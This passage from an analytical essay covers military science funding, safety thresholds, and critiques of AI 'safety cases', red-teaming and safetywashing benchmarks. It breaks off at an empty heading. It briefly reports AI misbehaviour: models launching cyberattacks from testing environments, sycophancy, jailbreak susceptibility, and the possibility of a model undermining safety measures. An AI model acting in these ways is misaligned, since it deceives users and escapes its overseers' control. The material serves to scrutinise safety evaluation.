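In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), published in the same journal, Daniel Kevles agreed about who was paying but described the effects more favourably. Defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, and physics flourished under them, including high-energy particle physics as well as fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. Kevles described the outcome as a "diversification" of physics that also tied it closely to national security research.

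Forman's percentages are compatible with both accounts. To claim that the military distorted physics, we need some idea of what physics would have looked like without it, and the physicists' own preferences don't provide a clean one. In *Physics Between War and Peace*, Galison (2005) describes how the Harvard physicist Edwin Kemble lobbied for expansion in late 1944. Kemble thought that the older problems in spectroscopy were largely solved and that nuclear physics was the most spectacular field of the day. He also told the university's president that national safety required more research, and that "pure science" would give the best return on the investment. It is hard to say whether someone like Kemble was following the military's interests or using them to fund his own.

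Joan Bromberg examined Forman's charge of distortion in the same field where he had made it. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics to show that people working on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions. Her main example is Marlan Scully, who also did extensive work on the foundations of physics. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, a history of the first experimental tests of Bell's theorem, cites her view that device research raised fundamental problems, which in turn inspired new devices. This is a good answer to the claim that device work drove out fundamental work in that field. But one physicist's career can't show how the whole discipline divided its time, and the same history describes people who worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics as "dissenters"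 from the dominant attitude that the theory's founders had already settled these questions.

Other cases support each side. The physicist Robert Dicke's group at Princeton studied gravity, which had little obvious military use, with money from the Office of Naval Research. According to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), the group often took up new directions before telling its funders. This became much harder after the Mansfield Amendment of 1970, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. On the other side, Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that the field of nonlinear optics grew out of the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers.

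Kaiser rejects Forman's explanation as "dollar determinism" because it leaves out how the money changed the work. He studied how quantum mechanics was taught. Before the Second World War, American courses spent time on what the theory meant. By the 1950s most of this had disappeared, although physicists had not solved the puzzles. Kaiser found that neither wartime habits nor the job market fitted the records well as an explanation, and that class size fitted better. In the mid-1950s, courses averaging about 13 students gave about 13 per cent of their material to interpretation, while courses with about 39 students gave less than 3 per cent. He cautions against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but later textbooks fit the pattern. When enrolments collapsed around 1970, the share of homework problems that asked for a written discussion rose from roughly 10 per cent to almost 50 per cent.

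If Kaiser is right, physics teaching moved away from philosophy without anyone at the Pentagon having to discourage it. The government wanted many more physicists, and professors with crowded lecture halls found calculations easier to set and mark. A study like Cochrane's could easily miss this kind of influence because it can't include papers that nobody had time to write.

The dispute is about which physics Americans did. Forman charged, in words that Kaiser quotes, that the work was less fundamental than physicists claimed, and Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, describes the "distorting" effects he wrote about as effects on research agendas. In reply, Kevles pointed to the range of fields that flourished, and Bromberg to the range of questions that one physicist could pursue. Neither side's case depends on the measurements being wrong. That is not very surprising, because the military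 wanted to use the results. A drug company can profit from a favourable trial as long as doctors believe it, at least for a while, but a navy will find out if its radar doesn't work. In AI, Scale AI is like the drug company when it sells Defense Llama, and the officers who would rely on the model are closer to the navy.

Sometimes a patron pays for a result it would have preferred not to hear. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) mention a military-funded study, based on interviews with refugees, which concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. They conclude from this and similar cases that military money made much research possible without determining what it found. Such a finding is more credible than a welcome one, since the patron's interest can't explain it.

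### What replication repairs

The first working laser shows how another laboratory can restore trust in a result. Theodore Maiman built it in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories, with company money. His managers feared that Columbia University would be first and pressed him to publish. *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper, and Hughes announced the laser at a press conference. Some scientists were sceptical. Most experts had expected an East Coast laboratory to win, and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories, a leading researcher, had already ruled out the kind of ruby that Maiman used.

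In August a group at Bell Laboratories built a near-copy of one of Maiman's devices and, in Bromberg's judgement, showed "beyond a doubt" that it worked. Bell had been one of the favourites to build the first laser, so it had no reason to want Maiman to be right. After Bell's result, anyone who wanted to know whether ruby could lase had little need to consider Hughes's motives.

In the invented example, a success report from an interested party has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an independent one has a ratio of 8. If the two tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 16, which raises the probability that the method works from 0.5 to 0.94. The second test provides most of the evidence, even if the company hid five failures, because a method that only looked good by luck would probably fail when someone else tried it. But if both laboratories rely on the same flawed measure, they can make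 the same mistake. For example, two teams that trained robotic arms on human feedback could both wrongly report success if their raters watched from the same misleading camera angle.

Replicating a result doesn't show whether the research question was the right one to choose. Bell's experiment confirmed that Maiman had a laser, but it couldn't show whether ARPA's $999,000 was better spent on lasers than on some other project. Similarly, an independent laboratory could confirm that an algorithm from DARPA's In the Moment programme resembles the military's trusted decision-makers, but that wouldn't be evidence about whether alignment research should aim for that resemblance.

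Neglected questions need funding, and it may take a lot of money to make a difference. The United States set up the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, between the two years in Forman's figures, but by 1954 the military's share of academic physics funding had still gone up.

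## Whether "safety" and "alignment" keep their meanings

Bell Laboratories could check Maiman's result because both groups meant the same thing by "laser". Reports that an AI system is safe are harder to check because an engineer, an AI company and a ministry may each use "safe" for a different property. A report can therefore be accurate in the sense its writers intended and still mislead a buyer who understands the word differently.

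Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse the AI safety field itself of co-opting the engineers' terms. They call this "safety revisionism" and argue that it makes it easier for unreliable systems to enter military use.

### How safe is safe enough?

*An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) describes a Los Angeles reporter who tested a manufacturer's soft drink bottles. A few dozen survived a rough drive over potholes. When he dropped a few dozen from a helicopter 100 feet up, only one broke. The one he put under a baby elephant's foot also broke. An elephant-proof bottle would cost more than anyone wants to pay, so somebody has to decide how strong a bottle needs to be.

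Khlaaf and Myers West take their account of that decision from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. For Starr, risk analysis included a scientific task and a public one. Engineers trace what could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe it would be, and look for ways to reduce it. The public task is deciding how much of the remaining risk to accept, which depends on people's attitudes and values that engineers can't calculate.

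A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or individual will withstand. A risk threshold is the level of exposure above which someone has to act and below which people may accept the risk. A country might tolerate a very small added danger from power stations, and its regulator might turn that into a threshold of one extra death a year per million residents. An engineer can check a design against that threshold, but not against the country's general tolerance.

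Starr also saw that people count harm in different ways. Someone who adds it up will treat 365 people disabled for a day as equal to one person disabled for a year. On what Starr called an individual scale, the second case is worse, because each further day harms the same person more. He thought that democratic governments mix this scale with a societal one, whereas autocracies and military organizations rely too heavily on the societal scale to protect themselves. He held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk.

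That is the basis of the political criticism of AI companies. If a company decides for itself how reliable a model must be before a ministry uses it, the people who measure the risk also decide how much of it others should bear. In a summary of the paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf complains of "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

Khlaaf and Myers West quote a proposal for nuclear power as an example of a threshold. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) suggested an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths a year per person, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, which he took to be about the level of routine risks that people accept. He added a much lower target for designers, to leave room for errors in the estimates. His abstract gives this target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million, but a risk of 10⁻⁸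 for each of a million people comes to 0.01 deaths a year, so one of the figures is wrong by a factor of ten. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce both figures. Solomon and Nelson took the target to be 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times below the upper limit, and worried that such a wide gap might mask any benefit of having a number at all. Their reading is safer to cite, but the error doesn't affect the argument about who should set thresholds.

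Khlaaf and Myers West write that broad democratic deliberation largely established American safety thresholds, and that the first risk analyses "cemented" them during the Cold War. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025, gives a more complicated account. In that account, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 without defining it. For the next two decades regulators licensed reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating it. The NRC's advisory committee asked for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, took public comment, issued a trial version in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986.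 Under the 1983 version, an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk from other accidents.

Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus on the right numbers. The proposed acceptable frequency of core melts ranged from 5 in ten million to 4.5 in a thousand per reactor per year, a factor of 9,000, and proposals orders of magnitude apart could be equally plausibly justified. Starr worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry. According to the NRC's history, his approach relied heavily on the industry's economic self-interest, because a company protecting its investment in a plant may often be stricter than the public would require. He wanted the regulator to cover what self-interest would miss, such as containment, which protects the neighbours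 but not the plant.

So Starr supports critics of industry less than the paper suggests, and AI is not unusual in lacking agreed thresholds early on. The criticism is stronger when applied to what companies say before those thresholds exist. A reactor operator in 1970 had no official numerical goal it could claim to have met, but a company that presents a "safety case" for an AI system today sounds as if it has met one.

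### What a safety level demands of a test

The table below lists the four Safety Integrity Levels, which Khlaaf and Myers West use as an example of a checkable threshold. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand, so a function that fails once in 1,000 demands reduces the risk a thousandfold. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives roughly how many consecutive failure-free trials a tester would need to show that the system reaches each level.

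| Level | Works when needed | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | more than 99.99% | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

The trial numbers come from the chance that a system gets through n independent trials without failing, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if it fails each trial with probability p. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the system passes every trial, the tester can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which is within level 2. To show that the rate is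 below 0.01 per cent, the tester needs about 3/0.0001, or 30,000, trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the number rises to about 47,000.

Suppose an army wants to use a model to tell hospitals from barracks among 10,000 buildings. If the model makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, that result is still compatible with about 30 mistakes among the 10,000 buildings. At level 4, the army should expect at most one.

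Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors accumulate when one system's output feeds the next, for example when software transcribes a call, translates it, recommends a target and then assesses the damage. If each of those four steps independently goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of results will contain at least one error.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the real use, a condition the paper insists on. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, 30,000 correct answers in English are weak evidence of how a model will perform on intercepted calls in Arabic, a language these models handle less accurately. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that the Israeli military used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza.

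They also describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting phones near cell towers. It missed people whose phones were switched off and children who didn't have one. The algorithm may have done exactly what its designers wanted, and in that sense not been misaligned, but it would still have undercounted the people at risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West refuse to use average human performance as a threshold for such tools, because AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. This is a good reason not to treat equal error rates as equal risks. Ten copies of a model may all make the same mistake, while ten analysts will tend to make different ones. But a defender of the tools might point out that tired analysts make mistakes too. A commander choosing between the model and the analysts still needs to know which would do less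 harm, and a threshold for the model alone isn't enough to determine that.

### "Safety case" and "red-teaming"

In established engineering practice, the threshold comes first. Engineers then look for hazards using methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The safety case comes last, and a regulator can use it to decide whether to approve the system.

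Khlaaf and Myers West found this order reversed in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, which refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". Under the engineers' definition, a safety case can't be used to set the target because its purpose is to show that a system meets one. They also object that the framework lists safety cases among its mitigations. People use a safety case to judge whether the mitigations are good enough, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

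Their other example is the "affirmative case", in which a developer argues that its model won't try to undermine safety measures or "cause large-scale catastrophe". The developers' documents don't specify how large a catastrophe counts or how unlikely it has to be. Without a definition of failure, nobody can work out how many clean trials would support such a claim.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a different way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means prompting a model to produce harmful output, which the developer uses to adjust the model's safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest established technique to this is stress testing, which uses extreme inputs to expose unknown failures. A ministry told that its supplier has done red-teaming might assume the supplier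 has practised dealing with intruders, when its staff have only tried to get harmful output from a chatbot.

According to the paper, language like this can mislead officials who manage risk into approving systems that only look safe. This could plausibly happen, but the paper's evidence about the Pentagon mostly concerns the choice of looser tests. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate these models for defence, looked at their general capabilities instead of following established safety practice. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Some officials plainly weren't misled. In 2023 Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

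In his 2026 memo, Hegseth accepted an unmeasured risk for the sake of speed, which is the arms-race reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West criticize. But he didn't say the models were safe. He admitted that something might go wrong when he wrote of "imperfect alignment", so a misunderstanding of the word "safety" can't explain why he wanted to deploy the models anyway.

### The case for new definitions

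AI researchers can fairly reply that fields often borrow words from one another. Cybersecurity took "red team" from military exercises. Khlaaf and Myers West's own definition of risk tolerance closely matches one for organizations in *What is The Difference Between Risk Appetite, Risk Tolerance and Risk Threshold?*, a guide from iZenBridge, which trains project managers. The overlap does no harm, because Khlaaf and Myers West say what they mean by the term.

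A more substantial reply is that fault analysis can start from how often parts fail, but a saboteur looks for the weakest point and keeps going back to it. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in 10,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, which would put it on the edge of level 4. An attacker who discovers wording that works can use it every time and pass it on to others, so for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100 per cent. The formula for clean trials doesn't help here because the attacker's requests are neither independent nor representative.

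Nuclear regulators faced the same difficulty. The NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low, but set no numerical limit. The paper's main historical model for AI thresholds therefore doesn't cover the kind of harm that many AI capability tests address. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that people worried about the misuse of technology long before AI. But testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon addresses a different question from fault analysis, and shouldn't be judged as a poor attempt at it.

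The people who run such tests still need to decide how much risk is too much. In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay about government control of AI, Leicht expects officials to ask whether someone will find a way around a model's safeguards. He expects companies to answer that there probably won't be many ways or that an attack would take time, and he doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence official. An official who wanted a better answer would have to say how many successful attacks are tolerable, which is the kind of threshold Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to set.

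Some later work answers part of their complaint. They acknowledge that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, a 2025 proposal by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, tries to make broad safety arguments easier to verify, but they object that it still lacks concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to judge what risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 and now describes safety case reviews before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. These reviews include analyses of how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. This is closer to the engineers' order, since the case now supports a claim about the system, but "manageable" is not a numerical threshold and the company decides which risks qualify.

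The two fields can also work together. Khlaaf was the lead author of a 2022 framework for analysing the hazards of language models that write code, and she and Myers West accept in their paper that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests. Their paper also suggests an easy way to fix the vocabulary. Engineers already use the broader term "assurance case" for arguments that have the same structure but aren't about safety. A developer could adopt that term and keep the structure without implying to a defence buyer that its system meets a military safety standard.

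### Two safety institutes change their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In the title of its announcement, the government promised to tackle security risks "to unleash growth". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes a narrower scope that covers only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and explicitly excludes bias and freedom of speech. The Center, an American advocacy group, linked the change to rivalry between the United States and China, and to a partisan dispute over whether "AI safety" should include emotional harm.

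The Center objected that AI systems can fail without an attacker. In English, "safety" includes protection from faults, while "security" suggests defence against someone. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The Center compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. A model that malfunctions while running an electricity grid could cause a disaster that nobody intended.

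Khlaaf (2025) had a different concern, warning that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear military AI systems before they were ready. She welcomed signs that the institute, which was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, might investigate the risks of these systems, but asked for independent evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry.

The new name may be more accurate by her own definitions. Her paper with Myers West classes the institute's approach as capability evaluation, and that approach was no closer to safety engineering when the institute had "safety" in its name. If Kyle was right that the work stayed the same, the renaming removed a misleading label. Britain also lost some work that the old name had covered if the Center was right that the scope narrowed.

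Testing since then has made misuse harder to distinguish from malfunction. Leicht reports that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's testing environments. In the Center's terms, an institute that was supposed to look for misuse had found a malfunction.

The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute had already moved towards security work under its old name, setting up a government taskforce in November 2024 to test models for capabilities and risks affecting national security. The Center for AI Policy had advised Americans not to waste time on the name, as long as their institute kept working on both misuse and technical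 faults.

One of CAISI's first published evaluations under the new name tested how easily attackers could hijack models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The second test concerns political content, which is close to bias, a subject Britain had ruled out.

Leicht writes that CAISI has since made an "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed", while intelligence agencies have gained influence over AI policy. A presidential order tells the National Security Agency to define which models fall under the national security authorities, and the government plans to classify the designations. Classifying them would make it much harder for outsiders to tell what "secure" means in a given case. By contrast, people could argue about the NRC's 1983 nuclear safety goals because they were public.

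### Borrowed credibility

When "safety" or "alignment" changes meaning, the change does harm if people keep relying on evidence that no longer applies. One way to check is to ask whether evidence gathered under the old definition still supports the claim under the new one. If it doesn't, and the speaker relies on the word's reputation anyway, the claim seems more credible than the evidence justifies.

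Safety cases earned their reputation in industries such as aviation, where engineers identified hazards for a stated use and compared the risk with a threshold. That record doesn't support a developer's document that has no threshold or stated use. The document may contain good research, but its credibility has to come from that research.

The British renaming does better, because a 2024 measurement of how much a model helped with cyberattacks would be equally good evidence under the institute's new name. It would be a mistake to take that result as proof that the model could safely run an electricity grid, whether or not the institute had "safety" in its name.

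"Alignment" is harder to use with the same meaning when one group adopts the term from another. If people prefer a chatbot's answers after training 70 per cent of the time, that is some evidence that it is aligned in roughly the sense used in the Pentagon's lexicon, but not that it will follow a commander's intentions under fire. The same problem arises when a company uses "aligned" to mean that a model follows its business preferences, or when officials treat obedience to the state as safety. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* reports that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. A model's good record of refusing to encourage self-harm would be no evidence of whether it was safe in that sense.

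Evidence of safety can also stop applying because the system has changed, even if the meaning of "safe" has not. Khlaaf and Myers West cite research showing that further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Meta's tests of Llama 3 would therefore be weak support for a safety claim about Defense Llama, even if both companies meant the same thing by "safe".

Engineers can also borrow credibility from earlier technology. Khlaaf and Myers West want defence officials to hold AI models to the thresholds that have long kept conventional systems dependable. But they write that AI systems pose an "intractable" number of risks compared with earlier technology, which makes it very hard to choose tests that represent real use. A language model with a level 4 label might therefore owe much of its credibility to simpler equipment that earned the label under easier conditions.

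Criticism of one kind of safety can also discredit another, because both go by the same word. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, starting with "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering is a large part of what makes power plants reliable. Vance was attacking caution about AI, but "safety" also covers the testing that keeps a reactor from melting down, and an official could mistake his complaint for a reason to relax that testing.

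## Claiming safety that is not there, and rejecting the idea because of it

Vance dismissed safety as hand-wringing. Others have come to distrust the word "safety" because companies use it so freely, much as critics of the technology industry came to distrust "ethics" a few years earlier. Their suspicion is often justified, but it can also lead them to reject an idea because of the people who misused it.

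Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to look responsible and fend off regulation. Safetywashing means presenting gains in capability, or ordinary product work, as progress in safety. Suppose a company trains a larger chatbot, which does better on a test of truthfulness only because it knows more. If the staff understand this but still advertise the score as a safety breakthrough, they are safetywashing. If they advertise it because they haven't noticed that larger models always do better on the test, they have made an honest error. Suppose the company also sets up a committee to review its products. If the committee catches only a few problems and the company claims no more than that, the work is sincere but weak. If the company uses the committee to persuade legislators that they needn't act, that is ethics washing.

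Outsiders can seldom see what the staff knew or intended, but they can compare the claim with the evidence. That may be enough to reject the claim but not to accuse anyone of dishonesty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by using the term whether or not anyone meant to mislead. One of their examples involves BBQ, a bias test whose creators included questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and they report nothing that shows an intent to mislead.

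Weak work can also look like a sham to people who expected something else. In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*, Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf describe four things that people in and around the industry call "ethics": moral justice, a company's values, its legal risks, and compliance with procedures. A social media company might review its moderation decisions rigorously and still apply its rules unevenly. Moss and Metcalf accept that such procedures, and the marketing around them, can work as ethics washing. They still value the procedures because a company needs a routine for turning a moral goal into decisions that somebody has to answer for.

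### Bietti's defence of ethics

Google, Microsoft and Facebook all published ethical principles for AI between 2018 and 2021. Technology companies also paid for academic work. Parviainen notes in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for an AI ethics centre. In 2023 a company could sponsor the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency for $75,000, which bought a displayed logo and a spoken acknowledgement. Parviainen adopts other scholars' term for this, a "virtue economy", in which universities supply ethics and companies buy it. The companies are paying partly for the scholars' independence, since praise from an employee would be worth much less.

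Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes how companies used "ethics" to argue for regulating themselves, and how many critics responded by trivializing ethics itself, as if it were the same as a company's ethics board or code of conduct. Bietti calls this response ethics bashing and traces it to three misunderstandings.

One view is that ethics is a communications strategy for hiding unethical behaviour. Some companies do use it that way, but a critic who objects to this is making a moral judgement, and needs ethics to explain what is wrong with it. Bietti sees ethics as a way of examining competing policies, and someone who examines them could easily conclude that self-regulation isn't good enough.

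Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees that critics shouldn't confuse a company's use of ethics with ethics itself, but asks why ethics did so little to resist being misused. He blames the habit of writing lists of principles, which are now so numerous that a company can choose the one that restricts it least. He also cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines made no difference to how software engineers behaved. In his view, people who write such lists share responsibility for what companies do with them. He is judging how well the lists work, not whether the principles are true, so his argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy.

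Critics also tend to think that any attention given to moral philosophy is taken from political representation and organizing. Bietti answers that philosophy helps people examine a practice together with the legal, political and economic institutions around it. Parviainen is more worried about how companies benefit when people treat ethics as separate from politics. Calling an activity ethical, and therefore unpolitical, is an effective political move that shifts attention from business models to principles. Some of the scholars van Maanen lists would replace ethics with human rights law, and others with the social study of technology or "data justice". Courts can enforce law, which is a clear advantage, but legislators can't decide which harms to forbid without making moral judgements.

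The remaining misunderstanding is that moral philosophy is "ivory tower" talk about problems that need practical solutions. Van Maanen partly agrees with the critics. He describes the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who sat on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed about what to do in a particular case. They began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind it. Van Maanen concludes that ethicists should start from cases and learn in detail how the industry works. His example counts against starting from principles, but it is also evidence that ethics can be practical, since the members usually agreed on cases.

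Tafani takes a harder line in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*. She argues that the industry's stories about "AI ethics" are themselves ethics washing, which lets companies escape legal regulation and carry on as usual, and that even people who see the abuse find it hard to think outside the framework. If that is right, a careful ethicist might help the companies without meaning to. That would be a good reason to stop advising them or to drop the "AI ethics" label, but not to doubt any particular ethical judgement, such as that hiring software should not mark women down.

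Industry funding may do more harm to the institutions than to the ideas. Parviainen cites Yochai Benkler's argument that universities give up their role as critics when they take the industry's money to study practices central to its business. Parviainen still wants to restore the credibility of academic ethics, partly by having ethicists work with social scientists to study the companies' power and profits.

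### How to measure safetywashing

AI safety has many numerical benchmarks, so researchers can check whether a better score reflects anything other than a more capable model. Ren and colleagues ran this check on dozens of models in 2024.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. The scores included 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, and −7.56 for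 Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny one.

Next they collected the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For each benchmark they calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capabilities score, which depends only on the order of the models. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties the correlation is

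1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical orders give 100 per cent, and opposite orders give −100 per cent.

Ren and colleagues used two benchmarks for alignment. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, and a language model grades the answers by criteria meant to match human preferences. MT-Bench scores correlated 78.7 per cent with capability, and Chatbot Arena scores 62.1 per cent. The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They concluded that the alignment benchmarks largely measure capability, so a laboratory could raise its "alignment" score by training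 a bigger model.

This comparison makes the alignment benchmarks look somewhat more like ability tests than they are. The capabilities score combines all twelve tests, so each test should correlate with it more strongly than with any other single test. Since the score accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation, a typical ability test should correlate with it at very roughly √0.708, or 84 per cent. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it, so something besides general ability must have affected the votes.

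| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people vote for | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
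| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Knows less that would help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations but also more sycophantic, so a model can know what is right without acting on it. Ren and colleagues found low or negative correlations for most of the bias tests and all of the jailbreak tests, counting anything below 40 per cent as low.

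Their work on calibration gives the clearest explanation of how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time, while for another both figures are 90 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A company could report the drop as better calibration, although calibration hasn't changed. In the study, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent for chat models, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

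### "Business alignment"

Ren and colleagues also discuss the charge that alignment has become "business alignment". According to this argument, researchers in practice reduce human values to preferences, and then to preferences about commercially useful tasks such as completing code, summarizing documents and editing copy. A model aligned in this sense is good at office work, but its score is weak evidence of whether it acts on broader human values.

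The phrase comes from a list of arguments for and against alignment research that the paper labels "dubious" and "intuitive". It is not one of the study's findings, though it could easily be quoted as one. The authors wanted to replace such arguments with measurements. Their figures are consistent with the charge, since a model that is better at office work will probably please more voters on Chatbot Arena. But they didn't measure how much of the voting concerned commercial tasks, or compare models' performance on those tasks with the models' values.

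They suggest three ways in which safetywashing comes about. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching, and researchers want grants from safety funders. The third is "safety by association", in which a paper counts as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. This is guilt by association in reverse, and a capability paper doesn't become safety research just because a safety team publishes it.

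### What a correlation leaves out

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. Warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines still matter if more capable models are better at giving them. Ren and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that such properties will probably improve anyway as models get more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero.

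Comparing different models also can't show what a method does to a single model. TruthfulQA might rank models of different sizes poorly and still be a reasonable test of one model before and after some training. Ren and colleagues considered a rule that researchers should hold the model constant, but doubted that it would last because earlier rules of this kind had not. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, which could produce a correlation between capability and safety scores even if the benchmark did measure safety. This can't be the whole explanation for MT-Bench, since the correlation was still 64.2 per cent among base models, which haven't had the usual chat training.

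The study's conclusion about alignment theory goes further than its evidence. Ren and colleagues use "alignment theory" to mean reasoning from hypothetical disasters back to research problems, and they call it "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their results are good evidence that people can't reliably guess which benchmarks will correlate with capability. But theorists mostly worry about rare failures in very capable systems, and Ren and colleagues concede that current alignment benchmarks don't meaningfully capture these. MT-Bench's high correlation with capability is therefore a criticism of that benchmark. Using it to dismiss the theory resembles the mistake Bietti found in critics who judged moral philosophy by companies' ethics boards.

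### What later studies found

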